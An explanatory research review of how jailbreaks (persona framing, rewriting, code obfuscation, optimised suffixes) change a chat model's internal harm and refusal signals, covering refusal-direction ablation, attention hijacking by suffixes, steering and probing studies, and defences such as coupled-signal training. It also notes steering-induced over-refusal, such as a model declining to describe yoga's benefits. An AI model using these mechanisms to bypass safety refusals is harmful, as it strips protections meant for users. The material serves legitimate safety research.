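# How jailbreaks change a language model's internal representations of harm and refusal

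## How researchers read harm and refusal in a model's activations

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to follow instructions and to refuse requests for harmful help. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which answer a harmful request with a refusal. They often add a stage that uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models this way, introducing the safety examples during fine-tuning. The model produces refusals with the same weights as every other answer, not with a separate filter, so researchers who want to know why refusal fails have to look for the cause among everything else the model computes.

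A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Four types come up again and again in this research:

- persona framing, which has the model play a character without its usual limits
- rewriting, which rephrases the request so that its purpose looks acceptable
- code obfuscation, which buries the request in a programming task
- the optimised suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that an automated search produces and the attacker appends to the request

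The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it gets answered. This rate can be very high even on recent models. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got compliant answers from that model on 0.3% of direct harmful requests and on up to 99.4% under one type of attack. But success rates do not carry over well from one model to the next. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to publicly released models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. Success rates also do little to explain why an attack works, so researchers have to look for an explanation inside the model.

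### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, as in the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

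$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. An experimenter can also add a vector at any point, and the rest of the computation then uses the modified stream.

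A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so activations in the middle of a request carry no information about how the request ends. Researchers therefore take most measurements at the end of the prompt, either at the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's request, or at the post-instruction tokens that follow it. The post-instruction tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two positions because they had observed that refusal depends heavily on the presence of the post-instruction tokens, which suggests that part of the decision forms there. The post-instruction tokens are also useful because their activations hold less of the prompt's subject matter and more of the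 computation that leads to the first word of the reply, according to Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) in *COSMIC*.

Papers name these positions differently, which causes confusion. In Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, the "last instruction token" is the tag that closes the instruction, which makes it a post-instruction token in the sense used here. Activations at that tag may track whether the model will refuse more closely than they track whether the request is harmful. Ball and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated their harmfulness analysis with an average over all the tokens.

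### Finding a direction and scoring a prompt

Most of this work assumes that a concept such as refusal varies along a direction in the space of activations. The standard way to find one is the difference in means. Take a set $D^{+}$ of harmful prompts and a set $D^{-}$ of harmless ones, record the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

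$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} h(x), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives the unit direction $\hat{v}$. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as the language and the template, and the averaging smooths out variation between prompts. The systematic differences between the sets remain, and these may include more than harm. For example, if the harmful prompts mention chemistry more often, $v$ is partly a chemistry direction.

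So the choice of prompts matters a lot. Arditi and colleagues contrasted 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks with 128 harmless ones from a general instruction set, without pairing them. In *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 pairs of questions with the same sentence structure, such as one about poisoning a dog and one about pampering it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs every harmful request with a handwritten benign one that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format.

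Pairing removes differences of topic and style but does not separate harm from refusal. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful question and answered the benign one. Harm and refusal therefore coincide perfectly in their data, and a difference in means cannot be used to tell which one it reflects. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their "refusal direction". The name describes the direction's effect on the model's behaviour, but its meaning could be closer to "harm" or "danger".

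Given a direction, there are two common ways to score a new prompt along it. The projection $\hat{v}\cdot h$ is how far the activation extends along the direction. The cosine similarity divides the projection by the activation's length:

$$\text{projection} = \hat{v}\cdot h = \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\hat{v}\cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the direction. The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, and scaling the activation up or down leaves it unchanged. This is convenient, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and differ in scale between models. For the same reason *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides its difference vectors by the average activation length at each layer before comparing models. Siu and colleagues prefer cosine because they want to know whether two activations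 express the same behaviour, regardless of how strongly. That is a sensible choice for their question. It is a riskier one when the question is whether a jailbreak has made a signal weaker, since strength is then the very thing at issue. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives the same warning for data in general: discarding length may be a mistake where length carries the strength of something.

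### Reading a signal and changing it

Computing either score leaves the model unchanged. So does using a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations or subtract one while the model runs, then observe the effect on the reply. A related intervention removes a direction by setting the activation's component along it to zero.

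A direction that predicts a concept well does not necessarily control it well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a continuous family of directions that ran from one tuned for classification to the plain difference in means. They compared steering effects at equal disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so that a direction could not score better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best at or beyond the best probing directions, towards the difference-in-means end. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so extending the result to refusal is an inference, but there is a general reason to expect it. Ordinary probes pick up patterns that predict a concept but have little effect on later computation. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and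 Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation, median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared chat models with copies whose weights use only four bits per number. In one setting, the projection onto the refusal direction was 1.42 lower in the compressed copy. Judging by the projection alone, we would expect that copy to comply more, but its behaviour did not shift.

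This is why researchers can test cause only by intervening on the activations. If a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and adds a vector, and the model begins to refuse, then the vector caused the refusal. Arditi and colleagues added their direction on harmless requests and removed it on harmful ones.

Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction disturbs a model. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had all succeeded and steered the model with a random vector of the same length as their actual steering vectors. Only 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model, and in some cases the random vector had merely garbled the answer. A steering result is therefore informative to the extent that its effect exceeds that of a random vector.

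### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and that activations average (4,1) on harmful prompts and (0,1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4,0), so the unit direction is (1,0), and the projection of any point onto it is the point's first coordinate. Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 2.

| Request | Activation | Projection | Cosine |
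|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (4,1) | 4 | 0.97 |
| Harmless | (0,1) | 0 | 0.00 |
| Jailbroken | (1,5) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Jailbroken, after adding 3 | (4,5) | 4 | 0.62 |
| Harmless, after adding 3 | (3,1) | 3 | 0.95 |

The model refuses the plain harmful request, which scores 4. The jailbreak moves that request to (1,5), where it scores 1, and the model answers. Adding 3 along the direction brings the score back to 4, and the model refuses again. But adding 3 also raises a harmless request from 0 to 3, and the model refuses that too. Arditi and colleagues saw this over-refusal in their experiments, where one steered model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

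A smaller push, between 1 and 2, would work better here because it would lift the jailbroken request over the threshold and leave the harmless one below it. This is possible only because the jailbreak left some of the signal in place. If it had lowered the score to 0, no uniform push could have separated the two requests. Real harmless requests also vary in how close they are to the threshold. Tests of over-refusal concentrate on the harder cases. For example, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measures over-refusal on safe requests with wording that sounds harmful.

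Restoring refusal by pushing along a direction shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the jailbreak worked by weakening it. In the example, the jailbreak lowered the first coordinate by 3 and raised the second by 4. In a real model, with a more complicated rule for refusing, the second change might have stopped the model from refusing, and a strong push along the first axis could still have overridden that change.

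A different jailbreak might move the plain request's activation from (4,1) to (4,5). The projection onto the direction stays at 4, but the cosine drops from $4/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.97$ to $4/\sqrt{41} \approx 0.62$ because the component perpendicular to the direction has grown. A fall in cosine therefore does not prove that the signal along the direction weakened. Jailbreaks could plausibly have this effect, since a persona or a programming task adds a lot of content to the prompt.

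Much of the published evidence uses cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which can fall even when the activation's component along that direction is unchanged, if the prompt adds enough at right angles to it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked decline in cosine similarity under jailbreak prompts and concludes that jailbreaks actively inhibit the refusal direction, but the decline alone does not establish this. Arditi and colleagues also plotted cosine similarity for an optimised suffix, and found that random suffixes of the same length left it high. This control rules out the possibility that any added text would lower the cosine, but not that the optimised suffix adds an unusual amount at right angles. Their separate projections of attention outputs are better evidence on that point.

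Cosine is still useful because most current models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. Extra length at right angles to the measured direction therefore dilutes the component along that direction that the next layer receives. Researchers can distinguish this dilution from suppression, which reduces the component itself, by reporting both projection and cosine.

These measurements have led to two views of how jailbreaks work. Li and colleagues, writing in terms of "safety patterns", propose that all types of jailbreak succeed by weakening one shared safety signal. The other view, which builds on the separate harmfulness and refusal directions described by Zhao and colleagues, is that different jailbreaks act on different signals. One attack may hide the harm in a request, while another leaves the harm visible and suppresses only the refusal.

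## The view that jailbreaks weaken one shared safety signal

Li and colleagues, whose paper also circulated as *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering*, start from the idea that a harmful request triggers a particular pattern of activity in a chat model that makes it refuse. On this view, a jailbreak disguises the request well enough that the pattern does not fully appear, so the model answers. If this is right, persona framing, rewriting and gibberish suffixes all succeed for the same reason, and one repair could work against all of them.

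### Safety patterns

To find the pattern, Li and colleagues used their 90 matched pairs of harmful and benign questions, ten on each of nine topics. For each pair that passed their filter, they took the activation at the last token of the harmful question and subtracted the activation at the last token of the benign one, at every layer. Each dimension $t$ of layer $l$ then has one difference per pair, with a mean $\mu_{l,t}$ and a variance. The safety pattern keeps the $N$ dimensions with the lowest variance and sets the rest to zero:

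$$SP_{l,t} = \begin{cases} \mu_{l,t} & \text{if dimension } t \text{ is among the } N \text{ with the lowest variance} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose one dimension changes by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 over three pairs, and another changes by −3, 1 and 8. Both average 2, but the first varies far less, so it ranks higher for inclusion in the safety pattern. The reasoning is that a dimension that shifts by the same amount for poisoning and for fraud probably tracks safety, while one whose shift varies widely between pairs probably tracks the subject. The mean of the differences equals the difference in means, so a safety pattern is an ordinary difference-in-means vector with its high-variance dimensions set to zero. Ranking by variance also selects dimensions that barely respond to anything, but these have little effect because their means are close to zero.

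In all eight chat models tested, subtracting the pattern while the model ran raised the share of harmful requests it answered on a standard benchmark to over 90%. This is causal evidence that the pattern contributes to refusal.

The opposite test, adding the safety pattern, matters more for explaining jailbreaks. Li and colleagues ran it on one model, Llama-2-7B-chat. They collected 50 successful prompts from each of three attacks and added the pattern to the model's activations as it processed them.

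| Attack | Success before | Success with the pattern strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 50 of 50 | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Nested rewriting, which places a reworded request inside another task | 50 of 50 | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Model-driven rewriting, in which a second language model revises the request | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 (10%) |

These three types of attack look nothing alike, and Li and colleagues built the pattern without using any jailbreaks. Yet this one vector stops most attacks of each type, which is the best evidence in the paper for a shared signal.

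This result comes from only one model, and the side effects of strengthening the pattern are unknown. Li and colleagues tested general ability only with the pattern weakened, which barely changed scores (from 47.04% to 46.89% for this model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects). A model that refused every request would also have produced low numbers in the table. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the strengthened model refuses harmless requests.

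The test also does not show whether the jailbreaks had weakened the pattern in the first place. For that, Li and colleagues rely on t-SNE, which reduces activations to a two-dimensional map. On their maps, strengthening the pattern moves jailbreak prompts in the same direction as the shift from benign questions to harmful ones. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together and does not reliably preserve directions or distances, so the maps are weak evidence.

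### One direction for refusal, and what a suffix does to it

Arditi and colleagues looked for something simpler, a single direction that controls refusal. They found one in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many of the harmful instructions in a set of 100, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers describe this as an existence proof, since they searched among many candidate vectors for one with these effects. It shows that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in these models, but not that jailbreaks work through that direction.

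The researchers studied one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the models. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one three times: alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The optimised suffix lowered the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, but the random suffixes did not.

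Arditi and colleagues also traced where the refusal signal came from. Each layer's attention has several heads, which work in parallel and draw on different earlier tokens. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions and projected each head's output onto that direction. The optimised suffix sharply reduced these projections. Adding unrelated content to a head's output would not reduce its projection, so the suffix was suppressing part of the signal at its source.

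The attention patterns suggest how the optimised suffix weakens the safety signal. These heads normally concentrate on the instruction, which contains the harmful content, but they shifted towards the suffix when it was added. Each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

This is the most complete account of a jailbreak in the early work, but as the authors acknowledge, it covers only one suffix on one small model. They also point out that it conflicts with an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that adversarial suffixes did not much alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can hold if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

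Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) later tested the suffix result at a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tried them on requests other than the ones they were optimised for. For every combination of suffix and request, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation back along the refusal direction (suppression) and how far it moved the activation at right angles to that direction (dilution).

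The push against refusal was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna 13B, the best predictor was how strongly the plain request already pointed along the refusal direction. On Qwen 2.5 3B, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21, with the other measures at their averages. On Llama 3.2 1B, it multiplied them by about 3. Movement at right angles had a smaller effect on every model, and on two of them it was associated with less success. These are correlations, and the measures explain about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Still, the basic finding of Arditi and colleagues holds up well for optimised suffixes.

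In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) analysed more than 1,000 suffixes, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply consistently made the jailbreaks fail, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally. Optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the final template token as other kinds of added text, and they reduced the harmful instruction's contribution. These effects were strongest for the suffixes that worked on the most requests.

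One comparison text, a handwritten jailbreak that presses the model to agree, did not dominate attention in the same way. If handwritten jailbreaks also weaken the refusal signal, they probably do so through a different mechanism.

The signal also has more than one source, and not all of them weaken. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces the refusal direction back to individual attention heads and finds two groups. Heads in early layers respond to plain harmful requests but become nearly inactive under attack, mainly because of the tokens the attack adds. Heads in middle layers stay strongly active and respond even more to the attack's own text. A successful jailbreak can therefore leave substantial harm-related activity in place. The one-signal view can still hold if refusal depends on the total signal reaching the end of the prompt, but "weakening" then describes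 that total, not every source.

### Vectors that carry over between jailbreaks

These suffix studies all concern a single type of attack. Ball and colleagues compared 26 jailbreak types across seven models, using 352 harmful requests. Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B were easy to jailbreak. The other three, all Llama models, resisted most of the attacks.

For each type that worked on a given model, they built a jailbreak vector. This is the average change in activation when that type of jailbreak is applied to a harmful request:

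$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h(x_j) - h(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a plain harmful request, $x_j$ is the same request with jailbreak type $j$ applied, and $D$ is a set of 282 requests. The activations come from a middle layer, at the tag that closes the instruction. A jailbreak vector directly measures what the jailbreak changes because it compares two versions of the same harmful request, whereas a safety pattern compares harmful requests with benign ones.

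If all jailbreaks work in the same way, their vectors should point in similar directions. They did on the four susceptible models, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. However, activations in language models tend to lie within a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated vectors somewhat similar. Ball and colleagues therefore made two comparison vectors, one from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak, and one from contrasting happy statements with sad ones. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, though the gap was smaller on MPT.

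These controls are useful, but neither wraps the request in extra text, as nearly every jailbreak does. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the added text itself. A better control would add equally long and elaborate instructions that do not jailbreak the model.

Steering provides a stronger test. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted each vector in turn, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. On the susceptible models, between 0.1% and 4.5% of the jailbreaks still worked after subtracting the average vector, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Subtracting the vector from optimised suffixes stopped every example of every type on both Vicuna models and Qwen, including persona framing and other attacks written in ordinary English.

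Some vectors did worse than average against particular types of attack. On MPT 7B, 55% of the attacks that impose odd style rules still worked after the vector from a jailbreak that asks for an encyclopedia article was applied. The Llama results show the same pattern as the other models' results but come from 37 to 50 examples of two or three attack types. On Llama 3.2 3B, 9% to 18% of the jailbreaks still worked with the jailbreak vectors applied, compared with 57% with the random vector.

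Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen. Steering stopped almost every jailbreak on Qwen, the model that lost the most accuracy. This damage alone is unlikely to explain the refusals, since most jailbreak vectors produced direct refusals while the random vector tended to add noise. But a vector that lowers accuracy by 16 points changes much more than a safety signal. Ball and colleagues expect that adjusting the steering strength and layer would reduce the loss, and later steering methods attempt this.

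### How much of the shared effect is harmfulness

Ball and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks share a mechanism, which is to make the request appear less harmful to the model. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. On most models, successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between the model's activations and this direction. The jailbreak vectors also pointed partly against the harmfulness direction on every susceptible model except MPT.

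They then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering test. If the vectors shared only harmfulness, the remainders should have worked no better than a random vector. The table gives the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each kind of steering.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
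| Vicuna 13B | 2.28 | 47.95 | 66.15 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44 | 39.74 | 56.54 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.11 | 29.58 | 61.25 |
| MPT 7B | 4.53 | 6.57 | 71.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 | 58.31 | 80.29 |

On Vicuna 13B, the full vectors beat the random vector by 64 points. With the harmfulness component removed, they beat it by only 18, so most of their effect depended on that component. Results were similar on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B. About half the advantage remained on Qwen. Almost all of it remained on MPT, so anything the jailbreak vectors share there is mostly not this harmfulness direction.

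Some of what survived may still be harmfulness because, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm. But that doesn't easily explain why removing harmfulness barely reduced the similarity between the jailbreak vectors, even though it removed much of their effect on most models. The 0.49 to 0.66 similarity therefore mostly reflects something else, perhaps the shared wrapper, and should not be taken as evidence that jailbreaks share a harm-suppressing mechanism.

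The size of the drop in harmfulness also doesn't reliably predict whether a jailbreak works. The largest drops came from two attacks that place the request among unrelated writing tasks. On Vicuna 13B, one of these succeeded on only 33% of requests, while a persona attack with a smaller drop succeeded on 97%. On Qwen, another persona attack reduced harmfulness relatively little but succeeded about 96% of the time. If jailbreaks worked only by hiding harm, we would expect the ones that hide it best to succeed more often.

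Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement. Ball and colleagues used cosine similarity, which unrelated writing tasks could lower without weakening the harmfulness component. They suggest two further explanations: the model may represent the request as harmful without this triggering a refusal, or its tendency to follow instructions may override the refusal. In both cases, the harm signal could stay strong while the jailbreak succeeds.

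In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs that different jailbreaks weaken a shared safety signal. They trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts at each layer of five Llama and Vicuna models, then applied them to seven kinds of attack. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the probes are least reliable in those layers. On Llama-2-7B, they reached about 99% accuracy only from around the tenth layer. In later layers, the attacks diverged. The probes classified some jailbreaks as safe throughout, but classified other successful ones as harmful by the end. This fits a finding by Kirch and colleagues that different attacks also trigger distinct activation patterns. He, Wang and colleagues caution that accurate probes do not show that the model uses the same information when it decides whether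 to refuse.

These seven attacks include all three from the strengthening test by Li and colleagues, and both studies ran them on Llama-2-7B. The probes classified nested rewriting as safe at every layer but model-driven rewriting as harmful in the final layers. Strengthening the safety pattern stopped both about equally well, cutting their success rates to 18% and 10%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts. But it suggests that one vector can reverse jailbreaks that affect the model quite differently, and therefore that stopping several jailbreaks with the same vector is not good evidence that they share a cause.

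## The view that different jailbreaks act on different signals

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent the request as harmful and then turn that into a refusal. If these are separate steps, attacks on each may need different fixes.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of this separation. They used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to find a harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B that separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% under two jailbreaks: an instruction to begin the reply with agreement, which worked about half the time, and an optimised suffix, which worked most of the time. The researchers concluded that the model's compliance was not due to mistaking harmful requests for harmless ones.

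High accuracy shows only that harmful and harmless requests remained distinguishable. The harm signal could have weakened a lot on harmful requests and still been stronger than on harmless ones, so the result is compatible with the drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured on the same model.

Zhao and colleagues provided stronger evidence by studying ordinary requests that models get wrong, such as harmful requests that they accept and harmless ones that they refuse. In these cases, harm and refusal come apart without any jailbreak. The researchers compared each activation $h$ with two reference clusters, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests:

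$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster, and a positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last instruction token, harmful requests tended to score high even when the model accepted them, and harmless ones tended to score low even when it refused them. At the post-instruction tokens the pattern reversed, and requests clustered by whether the model refused them.

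Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for this reversal. A model might accept a harmful request because, by the end of the prompt, it wrongly represents the request as harmless. The post-instruction tokens would then show the same pattern even if they tracked harm. The researchers had to intervene on the model to distinguish between the two explanations.

They took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the post-instruction tokens. The two are nearly perpendicular on Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so we can't distinguish them by their effect on refusal rates.

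The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model thus had to use a word of agreement for requests it judged harmful and a word that sounds like a refusal for those it judged harmless.

| Request | No steering | Steered along harmfulness | Steered towards refusal |
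|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" | Mostly "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The harmful row is more informative because the push towards refusal changes the answer there to "No", which is the answer for a harmless request. If the refusal direction represented harm, the push should have reinforced "Certainly". In the harmless row, the answer might stay at "No" simply because the push had no effect.

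When the researchers summarised the paper on an online forum, one reader objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because a real refusal would decline to answer the question. The reader suggested that the test might therefore show the refusal direction failing to produce a refusal. The authors replied that the name describes the direction's function. They think it works in a fairly shallow way, by prompting the model to produce words that mean refusal in context. They consider it an open question whether models also represent the broader idea of declining to answer. The objection weakens the claim that this direction represents refusal itself, but not the evidence that the direction differs from harmfulness, which the reader accepted.

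Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts' activations at the post-instruction tokens were generally closer to those of accepted requests than to those of refused ones. At the last instruction token, some types of jailbreak still looked clearly harmful. Extra content at right angles to both cluster centres could shrink these scores but not change their sign, so dilution alone does not explain the shift towards acceptance.

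The researchers used the surviving harm signal to build Latent Guard, a classifier that detects harmful requests from the model's own activations. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier, identified 17.8%. So in most of these successful attacks, the model still represented the request as harmful. The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

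### Which signal each attack suppresses

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three types of attack. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same two token positions Zhao and colleagues used, and examined only successful jailbreaks. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, where the two directions are well separated.

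| Request | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Harmfulness during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Active | Active | Strong |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Suppressed, below zero | Active | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Persona framing fits the idea that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Rewriting a request instead lowers its harm score below that of ordinary benign prompts, perhaps because the new wording resembles educational material. Code obfuscation produces little of either the harm or the refusal signal, so the model's activations look much like those for a benign request.

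For the last column, Chua and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones. The harm signal returned as the model wrote its answer, even when it had been missing at the end of the prompt. This recovery may look stronger than it is, because the researchers scored each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked. Under persona framing and rewriting, a refusal signal also returned, even though the model was complying. The researchers argue that this signal arrives too late to redirect the answer.

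In listing their contributions, Chua and colleagues say that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply, but their rewriting attacks succeeded with that direction active. The signal may have been too weak, or something else in the activation may have overridden it. The measurements can't distinguish these possibilities. Either way, not all successful jailbreaks cause a drop along this refusal direction.

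The pattern also varies between models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, persona framing and rewriting both left moderate to high levels of harmfulness and refusal, and persona framing was closer to plain harmful requests. Code obfuscation again looked benign. This may explain an apparent conflict with Latent Guard, which detected harm in most persuasion prompts even though persuasion is a kind of rewriting. That result came from a Qwen model, and Chua and colleagues also found that harmfulness remained after rewriting on Qwen.

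Differences between model families don't explain all of the conflicting results. In Llama-2-7B, He, Wang and colleagues found that their probes classified model-driven rewriting as harmful in the final layers. In the newer Llama, Chua and colleagues found that the same type of attack pushed harmfulness below zero in nearly all layers, with some of the strongest suppression in the last ones. The two studies used different models and measured harmfulness differently, so it would be premature to conclude that each type of attack has a fixed internal pattern.

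### Training the two signals to act together

If an attack suppresses only one signal, a model might resist it better when either signal brings on the other. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models for this. On a harmful prompt, their training penalises the model when either score falls below a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either score rises above zero. The same rules apply during the reply. Training also includes examples of refusals and a term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

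Average attack success over four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama (4.67-fold) and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen (4.75-fold). A language model graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1. The scores are therefore not shares of requests answered. Over-refusal did not rise on a test of safe requests that sound harmful, and on Llama it fell from 10.9% to 3.5%.

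Coupling the signals accounts for only part of the gain. In a comparison on three of the attacks, the original Llama scored 0.492. Training on refusal examples while preserving harmless answers lowered the score to 0.233, and adding the coupling roughly halved that to 0.120.

The results for individual attacks are more useful for explaining jailbreaks. The score for model-driven rewriting on Llama fell from 0.470 to 0.060, while the score for code obfuscation fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. We would expect this if rewriting leaves one signal for the training to build on and code obfuscation leaves almost nothing. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat the coupling.

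### More than two features

Refusal may involve more than two signals. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several refusal directions that work independently of one another. If refusal has several independent mechanisms, different jailbreaks could disable different ones.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested for shared features more directly. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on five models to predict whether each attempt would succeed. The probes used only the activation at the final token of the prompt. On new prompts from attack methods in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

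Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The probes did consistently better on a Mistral model that had no explicit safety training. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

The probes could also fail to transfer because they only identify which attack was used. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so identifying the attack is enough to predict success fairly well. This would not help with an attack missing from the training data, even if all the attacks worked in the same way. The failure to transfer therefore shows that the probes did not capture a shared feature, but it does not rule one out. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their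 probes cannot capture.

They also used the probes to steer the models, moving activations towards what the probe associated with success or failure. A linear probe shifts every activation in the same way, while the shift from a non-linear probe depends on the activation's current position. Shifts from a small non-linear network raised and lowered compliance more than linear ones did, at settings chosen to preserve general ability. So at least some of what these probes detect affects behaviour.

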